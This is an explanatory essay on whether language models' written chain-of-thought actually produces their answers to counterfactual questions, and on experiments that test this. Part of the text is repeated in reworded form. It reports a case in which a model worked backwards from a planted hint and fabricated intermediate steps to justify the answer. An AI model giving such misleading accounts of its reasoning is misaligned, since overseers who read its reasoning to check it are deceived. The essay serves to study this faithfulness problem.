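# Do language models need written reasoning to answer counterfactual questions?

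## What is a counterfactual question, and what would it mean to need written steps?

A counterfactual question asks what would be true, or would have been true, if some condition were different from the actual one. An example is "Would she have recovered without the drug?" Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out several steps before answering such a question. Researchers call these steps a chain-of-thought. If an experimenter forbids them and the model has to answer at once, its response is called a direct answer.

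A language model probably does sometimes work out its answer in the written steps. But it also does a lot of computation that it never prints, and that computation may determine the answer before the first step is written. The difference matters to anyone who reads the steps to check the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written steps accurately describe the model's computation.

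### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that researchers often use for experiments, has 36 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier positions to each vector, and further arithmetic transforms the result. The vectors passed between layers are called hidden activations. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A forward pass is a single run through all the layers, which yields one new token.

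To produce a whole sentence, the software adds each new token to the text and runs the model again, so the token enters at the bottom layer like any other input. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken intermediate steps feed back into their reasoning.

The loop matters because information inside a forward pass moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Suppose a question takes two steps, and the model doesn't have the result of the first step until layer 30 of 36. It then has six layers left to use that result. If the model writes the result down, the next pass can use it in all 36 layers. So writing gives the model more sequential steps and a place to store intermediate values.

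Attention lets later positions use the hidden activations at earlier positions as well as the printed tokens, so a value can carry forward without appearing in the text. A value passed on this way can't return to lower layers, so if the model first computes it at layer 30, later positions can use it only from layer 31 up. Multi-step computation that stays in the activations is called latent reasoning.

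### Three different tasks called counterfactual

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of familiar tasks. They treat a task as a function from an input to an output under a "world", meaning the conditions in which the task is done. The default world has the conditions people normally assume, such as base 10 for arithmetic, where 27 + 62 is 89. A counterfactual world departs from them. In base 9, 27 means twenty-five and 62 means fifty-six, so the sum is eighty-one, which is written as 100. Their other tasks include programming in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The general procedure is the same in both worlds, so a model that has learned it should do about as well in either, while a model that has learned habits tied to the usual conditions should do worse in the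 counterfactual world. To check that a model hasn't simply misread the instructions, Wu and colleagues also ask a much easier question about the changed world, such as which number comes next in base 9.

A different kind of counterfactual question requires a model to combine a false premise with facts it has stored. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, use the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The expected answer is Italy. To reach it, a model has to set aside one piece of its parametric knowledge (facts stored in its weights during training), that Paris is in France, while still retrieving another, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It can fail by ignoring the premise, or by relying so heavily on the prompt that it stops using its stored facts.

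The order of the steps matters here too. In "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?", the premise is clearly relevant because the question also mentions Paris. In the Eiffel Tower question, only the premise mentions Paris, so the model has to retrieve the tower's location before it can apply the premise. If the premise instead put New York in Canada, the right answer would still be France.

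Unlike these two tasks, a full counterfactual requires the model to work out something hidden about the past, at least as defined by Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose account of causation most of this literature follows. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) starts with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" and reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." The first takes Kennedy's death as a known fact, while the second is about how history would have gone without Oswald's shot, which leaves open whether Kennedy dies.

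Pearl makes the rerun precise with a structural causal model, a set of equations that say how each variable comes about from its causes and from background conditions that nobody observes. Take a model with one equation that matters:

y = 2x + u

Here u is the unobserved term. Suppose x was 3 and y was 7. What would y have been if x had been 5? Pearl's procedure for answering this has three steps.

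1. Abduction: use what actually happened to infer the unobserved term. Since 7 = 2·3 + u, u must be 1.
2. Intervention (Pearl's own word is "action"): throw out whatever equation or circumstance made x equal to 3, and set x to 5. Everything else stays, including u = 1.
3. Prediction: run the altered model forward. y = 2·5 + 1 = 11.

(This particular equation also allows a shortcut: x goes up by 2, so y goes up by 4, and nobody has to find u at all.)

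The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that the procedure defines what a counterfactual is in such a model, and that the answer depends on the equations. If the rule had been y = x + u, the same observation would give u = 4 and the answer would be 9. Step 2 also involves a choice that people don't always make. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) points out that Pearl's reading keeps the background conditions of the actual world and changes the laws, but one could instead keep the laws and suppose that the background had been different.

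Longer causal models need more calculation of the same kind. *Spatio-Temporal Graphical Counterfactuals* (2024) works through a chain of three variables with observed values 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and asks what the third would have been if the second had been 2. The third variable is 0.7 times the first plus 0.4 times the second plus its own unobserved term. Abduction gives that term as 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75, and prediction gives 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9. A person would want to write down the 0.75, but it isn't obvious that a language model has to.

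If the question about y = 2x + u also states that u is 1, the observation that x was 3 and y was 7 is no longer needed, because the answer comes from putting x = 5 and u = 1 into the equation. The question is then interventional, meaning that it concerns the result of setting a variable and requires no inference from past observations. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) gives the general rule that a question is interventional when its abduction step is empty and its intervention step is not.

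Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, base their whole test on that difference. In one of their word problems, a caterer charges $68 a tray, takes 14% off the food, and adds an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the model has to work out what eleven would have cost. The food for six comes to $350.88 after the discount, so the fee is 50 cents a tray, and eleven trays would have cost $648.78. The interventional version has the same wording but states the fee. They do the same with short computer programs that contain a hidden number r. One program returns r minus the input when the input is 15 or less, with r from 2 to 8. If the input was 10 and the output was −4, r was 6.

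Sometimes more than one hidden value fits what happened. Suppose the same program returned only the remainder after division by 4, and an input of 10 gave 0. Then r could have been 2 or 6. Vashishtha and colleagues deliberately add such remainders to some programs and score a model against the full set of answers that fit. In Pearl's general version, abduction gives a probability for each possible value of u.

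By this standard, base-9 addition is not a full counterfactual, as Vashishtha and colleagues note, because it amounts to an intervention that sets the base to 9. The Eiffel Tower question also looks interventional, since answering it doesn't require inferring a hidden value from an observed outcome. The distinction matters because the models Vashishtha and colleagues tested in 2025 did markedly worse when they had to infer the hidden value than when the question supplied it. A finding about one of the three tasks may not carry over to the others. Base-9 addition mostly tests whether a model can keep to an unfamiliar rule, the Eiffel Tower question tests whether it can retrieve two facts in the right order, and Pearl's kind of counterfactual requires it to infer a value that is in neither the prompt nor the weights.

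### What "necessary" could mean

The claim that models need written steps could mean at least three things, and evidence for one can give almost no support to another.

Needing written steps could mean that no model could answer without them. This claim is about what a stack of layers can compute in one pass, and a single model that correctly answers new questions without writing any steps would refute it. The claim also has to specify the size of the question, because a fixed number of layers allows only so many steps in sequence. A model might not need text for y = 2x + u but still need it for a program whose loop runs a thousand times.

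Needing written steps could also mean that a particular model can't answer counterfactual questions without them. The obvious test is to require a direct answer from the model. A failure is evidence only about that model and its training, and another model may pass.

Needing written steps could also mean that this particular answer came from the text. We can't tell whether it did from the model's abilities alone. Someone who can add 27 and 62 in her head may still do it on paper and copy the total from there, so a smudged digit would change her answer. Similarly, a model might be able to get 11 directly and still, on a given occasion, take it from its own written line about u. And if a model fails without text and succeeds with it, something about the text helped, but it may not have been the content.

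### Where an answer could come from

Suppose a model answers the question about y = 2x + u by writing "u = 7 − 6 = 1, so with x = 5, y = 10 + 1 = 11". The model could have produced the 11 in four ways.

The written steps may be part of the computation. In that case, the model doesn't have the value of u until it writes the 1, and later forward passes use that 1 as input. If an experimenter changes the 1 to a 2, the model should finish with 12.

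The written steps may only report an answer the model has already computed, in which case the activations already held 11 at the end of the question. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, call the two cases computation and rationalisation. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes work in which many reasoning tokens looked like explanations of a decision already made. Barez and colleagues retell a case in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with a planted hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to fit.

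A report can still be accurate. A model could find u = 1 and then y = 11 inside its layers and afterwards write down exactly those steps, even though it didn't need to write them to get the answer. Written reasoning is usually called faithful when it matches what produced the answer, but whether these steps qualify is partly a matter of definition. Barez and colleagues require that the conclusion causally depend on the written steps, so these steps would not be faithful under their definition.

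Both routes may exist at once. The activations may contain one estimate of the answer and the text another, and the final token may depend on either or on a mixture of the two. Barez and colleagues allow for this when they write of answers that come "fully or partly" from a hidden route. They also describe a model that writes the long side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 a line later without comment. The model evidently used some of the text and overrode some of it. Li and colleagues point out that if corrupting the chain changes the answer, the chain had an influence, but the model may have used something else as well. I expect mixtures to be common, though that is a guess.

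## What is a counterfactual question, and what would it mean to need written steps?

A counterfactual question asks what would be true, or would have been true, if some condition were different, such as "Would she have recovered without the drug?" Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out several lines of reasoning before they answer such a question. Researchers call this reasoning a chain-of-thought. If an experimenter forbids it, the model has to give its answer immediately, which is called a direct answer.

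A language model's written steps probably do sometimes produce its answer. But the model also does a great deal of arithmetic that it never prints, and that arithmetic may fix the answer before the first step is written. The difference matters to anyone who reads the steps to check the model, as many people do. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 and found that in 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the written steps being a true account of the model's computation.

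### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that researchers often use, has 36 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the vector at each position using the vectors at earlier positions, and further arithmetic transforms the result. Hidden activations are the vectors that pass between layers. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A forward pass is a single run through all the layers, which yields one new token.

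To produce a sentence, the software adds each new token to the text and runs the model again, and the token enters at the bottom layer like the rest of the input. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken intermediate steps feed back into the reasoning.

Feeding written output back into the model matters because information moves only from lower layers to higher ones within a forward pass. Suppose a question takes two steps, and the model finishes the first only at layer 30 of 36. It then has six layers left for the second. If it writes down the first result, the next pass can read that result at the first layer and use all 36 layers for the second step. Writing therefore lets the model do more steps in sequence and gives it a place to store intermediate results.

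Attention also lets later positions use the hidden activations at earlier ones, so the model can carry a value forward without writing it down. However, if the model first computes a value at layer 30, later positions can use it only from layer 31 up. Multi-step computation that stays in the activations is called latent reasoning.

### Three different tasks called counterfactual

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks. They treat a task as a function from an input to an output under a "world", meaning the conditions under which someone carries out the task. The default world is the one people normally assume, such as base 10 for arithmetic, where 27 + 62 is 89. A counterfactual world has different conditions. In base 9, 27 means twenty-five and 62 means fifty-six, so their sum is eighty-one, which is written as 100. Other tasks include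 a version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The general procedure is the same in both worlds, so a model that has learned it should do about as well in either, while a model that has learned habits tied to the default conditions should do worse in the counterfactual world. To check that a failure isn't just a misread instruction, Wu and colleagues also asked a much easier question about the changed world, such as which number comes next in base 9.

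Combining a false premise with stored facts is a different task. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) uses the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The intended answer is Italy. To reach it, a model has to set aside one piece of its parametric knowledge (the facts that training has stored in its weights), that Paris is in France, while still retrieving another, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It can fail by ignoring the premise, or by relying so heavily on the prompt that it stops using what it has stored.

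The order of the steps matters here too. "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?" mentions Paris in both the premise and the question, so the premise is clearly relevant. The Eiffel Tower question mentions Paris only in the premise, so the model has to retrieve the tower's location before it can apply the premise. If the premise put New York in Canada instead, the right answer would still be France, because the premise would be irrelevant.

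Much of this literature follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation. His full counterfactual requires working out something hidden about the past, which neither of these tasks does. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) starts from a pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" and reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." They judge the first by holding Kennedy's death fixed as a known fact, and the second by imagining how events would have unfolded without Oswald's shot, leaving open whether Kennedy dies.

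Pearl makes the rerun precise with a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its causes and of background conditions that nobody observes. Take a model with one equation that matters:

y = 2x + u

Here u is the unobserved term. Suppose x was 3 and y was 7. What would y have been if x had been 5? Answering this takes three steps.

1. Abduction: use what actually happened to infer the unobserved term. Since 7 = 2·3 + u, u must be 1.
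2. Intervention (Pearl calls it "action"): throw out whatever made x equal to 3, and set x to 5. Everything else stays, including u = 1.
3. Prediction: run the altered model forward. y = 2·5 + 1 = 11.

(This particular equation also allows a shortcut: x goes up by 2, so y goes up by 4, and nobody has to find u at all.)

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that the procedure defines what a counterfactual is in such a model, and that the answer depends on the equations. If the rule had been y = x + u, the same observation would give u = 4 and the answer would be 9. Keeping u fixed is also a choice. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) points out that Pearl's reading keeps the background conditions of the actual world and changes the laws, but one could instead keep the laws and suppose a different background.

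Counterfactual questions about longer causal chains require more intermediate calculations. *Spatio-Temporal Graphical Counterfactuals* (2024) works through a chain of three variables with observed values 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and asks what the third would have been if the second had been 2. In that model, the third variable is 0.7 times the first plus 0.4 times the second plus its own unobserved term. Abduction gives that term as 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75, and prediction gives 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9. A person would want to write down the 0.75, but it isn't obvious that a language model has to.

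If the question about y = 2x + u also states that u is 1, the observation that x was 3 and y was 7 is no longer needed, because putting x = 5 and u = 1 into the equation gives the answer. The question is now interventional, meaning that it concerns the result of setting a variable and requires no inference from the past. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) gives the general rule that a question is interventional when the abduction step is empty and the intervention step is not.

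*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on that difference. In one of its word problems, a caterer charges 68 dollars a tray, takes 14% off the food, and adds an undisclosed service fee per tray. Six trays cost 353.88 dollars. What would eleven have cost? The food for six comes to 350.88 after the discount, so the fee is 50 cents a tray, and eleven trays would have cost 648.78. The interventional version is the same except that the fee is given.

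They do the same with short computer programs that contain a hidden number r. In one program, r is a number from 2 to 8. For inputs up to 15, the program returns r minus the input. For larger inputs, it adds r and the input if r is below 5 and multiplies them otherwise. If an input of 10 gave −4, then r was 6, and an input of 20 would have given 120. An observed output doesn't always determine r. If the program returned only the remainder after division by 4, and an input of 10 gave 0, then r could have been 2 or 6, and an input of 20 could have given 2 or 0. Vashishtha and colleagues deliberately add a remainder step like this to some programs, and score a model against the full set of answers that fit.

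Vashishtha and colleagues argue that base-9 addition is not a full counterfactual by this standard, because it amounts to setting the base to 9. The Eiffel Tower question also looks interventional, since answering it doesn't require inferring a hidden value from an observed outcome. The distinction matters because the models Vashishtha and colleagues tested did markedly worse when they had to infer the hidden value than when the question supplied it. So a finding about one of the three tasks may not carry over to the others. Base-9 addition mostly tests whether a model can follow an unfamiliar rule, the Eiffel Tower question tests whether it can combine a premise with a stored fact, and Pearl's kind of counterfactual requires it to infer a value that appears in neither the prompt nor the weights.

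### What "necessary" could mean

The claim that models need written steps could mean at least three things, and evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

Needing written steps could mean that no model could answer a counterfactual question without them. That is a claim about what a stack of layers can compute in one pass, and a single model that answers new questions correctly without writing steps would refute it. Anyone making this claim also has to specify the size of the question, because a fixed number of layers allows only so many steps in sequence. A model might not need written steps for y = 2x + u but still need them for a program whose loop runs a thousand times.

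Needing written steps could also mean that a particular model cannot answer correctly without them. The obvious test is to require a direct answer. A failure is evidence only about that model, with its particular training, and the next model may pass.

Needing written steps could also mean that this particular answer came from the text. We can't tell whether it did from the model's abilities alone. Someone who can add 27 and 62 in her head may still do it on paper and copy the total, in which case a smudged digit will change her answer. Similarly, a model might be able to get 11 directly but still take it from its written line about u on a given occasion. And if a model fails without text and succeeds with it, something about the text helped, but not necessarily its content.

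### Where an answer could come from

Suppose a model answers the question about y = 2x + u by writing "u = 7 − 6 = 1, so with x = 5, y = 10 + 1 = 11". It could have produced the 11 in four ways.

The written steps may be part of the computation. In that case, the model does not have the value of u until it writes the 1, and later forward passes use that 1 to compute the answer. If an experimenter changes the 1 to a 2, the model should answer 12.

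The written steps may only report a result the model has already reached. In this case the activations already held 11 at the end of the question, before the model wrote any steps. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) calls this rationalisation, as opposed to computation, and *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) cites work suggesting that many reasoning tokens may explain a decision after the fact. Barez and colleagues retell a case in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with a planted hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 to fit.

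A report can be accurate, however, and still be unnecessary for reaching the answer. A model could find u = 1 and then y = 11 inside its layers, and afterwards write down exactly those steps. Written reasoning is usually called faithful when it matches what produced the answer, but whether this chain qualifies depends partly on the definition. Barez and colleagues require that the conclusion causally depend on the written steps, so this chain would not meet their definition.

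A model may use both routes at once. Its activations may carry one estimate of the answer while its text carries another, and the final token may depend on either or both. Barez and colleagues allow for this when they write of answers that come "fully or partly" from a hidden route. They also describe a model that writes the long side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 a line later without comment. It is hard to rule out a mixture by experiment. If corrupting the chain changes the answer, then the chain had an influence, but the model may have used other information too, as Li and colleagues concede about their own filter.

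Or the text may help only because each extra token, whatever it is, gives the model another column of activations to compute in. Researchers test this with filler tokens, meaningless text such as a row of dots or a count upwards from 1. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that filler did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks, although a small transformer (the type of network described above) could learn to use it on a puzzle about sums of three numbers. Some larger models do benefit. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3, a large open model, on chains of simple equations with no written working. It got 31% right without filler and 61% with filler between the question and the answer.

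This evidence is indirect, since the equations contain no what-if and nothing hidden to infer. Still, a gain from writing can't automatically be credited to what the model wrote. Brauer and colleagues also looked at where the intermediate values appeared in the activations. With 25 dots, the values were spread across the dots in the same order, from lower layers to higher, as in a single pass without dots. Written working produced a different pattern on this task, with each value appearing just before the position where the model wrote it.

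In these experiments, "counterfactual" can also describe a change to the model's written reasoning. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) describes a "counterfactual editing protocol", in which a second model rewrites one step of a chain into something plausible but different, and the experimenters check whether the answer changes. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses "counterfactual interventions" for similar changes to single steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, refer to counterfactual runs, though their questions are lookups in a list of invented facts. "Edited reasoning" is a clearer name for a chain that experimenters have changed, cut or replaced. Experimenters can edit the reasoning behind any question, so a paper with "counterfactual" in its abstract may contain no counterfactual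 questions.

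## Which tests can tell whether written steps compute the answer or report it?

Researchers have six main ways to test whether an answer came from the written steps. They can make the model answer immediately, replace the steps with filler, cut the steps short, change one of them, look for the answer in the activations before the model writes anything, or swap activations while keeping the written text the same. Each test can mislead, and the reasons are easiest to see by applying all six to the same question.

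Vashishtha and colleagues' program, which has a hidden number r from 2 to 8, suits this kind of test well. For an input x up to 15, it returns r − x. For a larger x, it returns x + r if r is below 5, and r × x otherwise.

Suppose a model is told that a program returned −4 when x was 10, and is asked what the program would have returned if x had been 20. The model writes "r − 10 = −4, so r = 6. Since 20 is above 15 and 6 is not below 5, the output is 6 × 20 = 120."

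That is correct. Each of the seven possible values of r would give a different answer (22, 23, 24, 100, 120, 140 or 160), so even a wrong answer can show which r the model used.

The experiments cited below used tasks other than counterfactual questions, such as exam questions, lookups in a list of facts, and code with nothing hidden. Their results are therefore indirect evidence, but the logic of the tests also applies to counterfactual questions.

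### Taking the text away

If the model gets 120 in a direct answer, and does equally well on many new programs of this kind, it doesn't need written steps for programs of this size. It may still use written steps whenever it produces them.

A wrong direct answer is harder to interpret, because the model may be unused to answering such problems with just a number. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, reduced this problem by showing the model the same four solved examples in both conditions, with the reasoning removed for direct answers. With the hidden-number program, the experimenter can also state in the question that r is 6, which removes the abduction step. If the model then answers 120 directly but fails when it has to infer r, the format didn't cause the failure. The model either can't infer r without writing out steps or can't do both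 that inference and the remaining steps in one pass.

Accuracy can also hide an effect of the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave eight multiple-choice tasks to a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). On a set of logic questions, written steps changed which questions the model got right but raised accuracy by only one percentage point. The model's answers depended on the later steps more in this task than in any other except algebra word problems.

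In the filler test, the experimenter replaces the two written sentences with dots that take up the same number of tokens. If the model gets 120, the extra positions were enough without the words. Lanham and colleagues tried lengths from zero up to the longest of 100 chains sampled for a question, in steps of five tokens, and found no gain in accuracy.

A long row of dots may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so a lack of improvement with dots doesn't prove that the content of the written steps matters. Lanham and colleagues suggest this unfamiliarity as a reason why accuracy fell slightly on two of their tasks. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes work in which a learnable "pause" token did improve performance, so a model may need training with empty positions before it can use them.

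Pan and colleagues attribute such gains to the extra computational depth that more tokens provide, but this seems to overstate the depth that dots fixed in advance can add. The next input is a dot whatever the model has worked out, so it can't carry a result back to the bottom layer as a written 6 can. A model that fails with dots and succeeds with words may need to feed its intermediate results back in this way.

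### Cutting the text short

In the truncation test, also called early answering, the experimenter stops the reasoning partway and makes the model answer. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning after each sentence in turn and compared the model's answer with the one it gave after the full chain. When the answers matched, the researchers took the rest of the reasoning to be post hoc, meaning written after the conclusion was settled.

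What this test shows depends on where the experimenter stops the written steps. If the experimenter stops the example after "r − 10 = −4" and the model answers 120, it didn't need to write the 6. Stopping after "r = 6" is much less informative, because only an interventional question remains, and a model might multiply 6 by 20 in a single pass while still depending on the 6 it had written. A researcher who reports that a model could have stopped halfway therefore also has to say which steps it had already written.

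A correct early answer also doesn't show that the model had the answer when the text stopped. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, point out that the prompt for an answer gives the model a few more forward passes, in which it can combine what it has worked out so far. The model might have computed 120 only in response to that prompt.

They therefore compared forced answers with two other readings taken at the same point. One was from a probe, a small classifier trained to read the answer from the activations. The other was a second language model's judgment of which answer the reasoning so far pointed to. This second model could reply that the text was insufficient, which made it less likely to solve the problem itself. If the probe and the forced answer are right long before the second model can identify the answer from the text, the first model has information that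 it hasn't written down. In DeepSeek-R1, a large open model trained to reason at length, the gap between them and the second model was wide on general exam questions that mostly test recall and narrow on graduate-level science questions.

### Changing a step

The experimenter changes "r = 6" to "r = 3" in the example, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. Without the deletion, the model could copy the answer from "6 × 20 = 120". With r = 3 the program adds instead of multiplying, so a model that uses the edited text should answer 23, while a model whose text only reports an answer it already has should still give 120.

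Lanham and colleagues had a language model write a plausible mistake into one sentence of the written reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. An edit with a known consequence gives stronger evidence, because many disturbances could change a model's answer from 120, but few would change it to exactly 23. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which every edit implies one correct output. In one task, the model writes out the variables of a short Python function step by step, the experimenters change a value, and the function's rules determine the new correct output.

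Somov and colleagues also separate agreement with the written steps from reliance on them. A model that writes r = 6 and answers 120 agrees with its own text, even if it got 120 directly from the program. Their strict measure therefore counts an answer as faithful only if it matches the steps both before and after the edit. On the Python task, requiring a match after the edit as well lowered the score of the largest model they tested from 74% to 16%.

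If a model's answer changes when its written steps are edited, the answer is sensitive to those steps. This doesn't show that the steps are necessary, meaning that the model can't reach the answer without them. A model could answer 120 every time without written steps and still answer 23 when its reasoning is edited to include "r = 3".

Cox and colleagues found this pattern in five small models. One of their tasks was to decide whether a statement about history contained an anachronism. Written reasoning helped less on this task than on any of the others, and replacing it with an ellipsis changed few answers. But when they replaced it with reasoning for the wrong answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time. An experimenter who ran only this second test might have concluded that the models needed the written reasoning to reach their answers.

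A model can also get a low sensitivity score even though it needs the written steps. Suppose it reads the edited step "r = 3", continues with "but 3 − 10 is −7, not −4, so r must be 6", and answers 120. The usual scoring counts this as ignoring the edit, but the model may have needed written steps to correct the error.

The model can detect this edit because it contradicts the observation, which is still in the prompt. Somov and colleagues also warn that a model may treat an altered step as an inconsistency in the prompt instead of following it. Cox and colleagues add that overruling the text can be sensible, since a model that was confident in its first answer may do better to return to it than to continue from faulty reasoning.

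An experimenter can reduce the problem by checking the continuation for signs of a repair, but a model may correct the error without writing the correction down. It is better to use an edit that nothing in the prompt contradicts. The version of the program that returns only a remainder allows this, because an observed 0 fits both r = 6 and r = 2. Changing the written 6 to a 2 would introduce no error, and the answer for x = 20 should change from 0 to 2.

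A model may also follow the edit and then get the sum wrong. To allow for this, Somov and colleagues let some models pass their steps to an external tool that did the final calculation, and most of the failures to follow edits disappeared. They took this to mean that much of the trouble lay in the calculation, but for the Python task they concluded that capable models had been bypassing the trace and solving the function directly. The tool alone can't separate these explanations, because it both removes the arithmetic and forces the model to copy out the edited steps. Checking which wrong answer the model gives would help more. In the hidden-number example, a model that bypasses the edit gives 120, while one that reads the 3 and picks the wrong branch gives 60.

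### Reading the activations before the text begins

An experimenter can use a probe to look for the answer in the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. This involves running the model on many questions, recording the activations at that token, and training a simple classifier to predict the answer from them. The classifier then has to work on questions that weren't used to train it.

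Cox and colleagues used questions with two possible answers. They averaged the activations for each answer and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They then measured how closely the activations for a new question matched this direction. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their probes scored above 0.9 on most tasks. They scored lower, between 0.69 and 0.88, on logical deduction, where writing helped most overall. We would expect this if those models worked out the deductions in the text. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a fast-growing group of studies that read answers from activations in this way.

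For the hidden-number program, it would make sense to probe for r and for the final output separately. If a probe can read r = 6 at the end of the question but not 120, the model may have done the abduction silently and computed the prediction only in the written steps. Probing only for the final output would miss the silent abduction.

But a value that a probe can read may have no effect on the answer, because activations contain a lot of information that the model never uses. The probe may also compute the value itself. Here r is the observed output plus x, or −4 + 10. If the activations hold those two numbers in a simple form, a probe that only weights and adds its inputs can produce the 6, even if the model never did. The final output is a better target, since it depends on which branch applies. A classifier given only the numbers in the question would show how much a probe could compute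 from the input alone.

A probe's failure to find the answer also proves little. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, simple probes that used one token at a time did about as well as guessing on long reasoning texts, but probes that combined information from many tokens succeeded on the same texts.

Another weakness of a probe placed late in the reasoning is that it may be reading information copied from the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) makes this point and gives an example where the result depended on the probe's position. Up to three quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe for the model's decision scored 0.64 to 0.68 on the same kind of scale, no better than a classifier working from text alone. At the end of the reasoning it reached 0.976. Testing only at the end would have made the decision look easy to read without showing when the model had made it.

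To test whether an answer that can be read from the activations affects the model's output, the experimenter has to change it. Cox and colleagues added their direction to the activations while the model was writing. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than adding an unrelated direction of equal size. But they added their direction at every position, including the one where the model gave its answer, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the final word directly.

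### Swapping activations while the text stays the same

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. In the usual form, described in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), the experimenter runs the model on an input it answers correctly and on an altered input it gets wrong, then copies selected activations from the successful run into the failed one. If this restores the correct answer, those activations carried information the task requires.

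Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane adapted this to written steps. In the example, their method would start with a second run in which the program returned −7 at x = 10, so the model wrote "r = 3". The experimenter saves the activations at the token 3 and inserts them at the token 6 in the original run, leaving the written text as "r = 6". The model then writes the rest of its reasoning, and the experimenter checks whether it ends with 23 or 120.

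An answer of 23 would mean that the later computation took the value of r from that position. Like the result of an edit with a known target, it would be more specific evidence than a loss of accuracy. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran the text edit on the same items and found that the patch produced the target answer somewhat less often than the edit did (76.9% against 88.2% in Qwen3-4B). They conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its steps. However, the two interventions aren't quite equivalent, because an edited word can affect every layer, while a patch affects only the layers above the insertion point.

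Whether patching shows an effect can depend on the layer. Near the bottom of the stack, the activations at a token mostly identify that token, so patching them is close to editing the text. Near the top, later positions have already received the information they use through lower layers, so a patch does nothing even if the model relied on the step completely. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) warn about this in *Bypassing the Rationale* when they interpret their own low scores. No effect at one layer means that information from the written steps no longer passes through that layer, but the model may have read the steps at a lower one.

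Patching can also damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with the step, so experimenters need controls. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane inserted the same activations at random positions, which rarely produced the target answer. They also patched the underlying fact in the prompt, to see how often any patch of this kind could succeed. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues patched the reasoning with activations from a run without reasoning, and measured how far the model's log-probability for a reference answer fell. They did the same at randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning and combined the two drops:

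score = (drop at reasoning − drop at other positions) / (drop at reasoning + drop at other positions)

Drops of 0.6 and 0.2 would give a score of 0.5. The score is set to 0 if the numerator is negative or both drops are tiny. Qwen3-4B averaged 0 on this measure, although Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that about three quarters of its steps carried their value forward. The two studies used different questions and measures, so a single patching score is weak evidence of how a model reasons in general.

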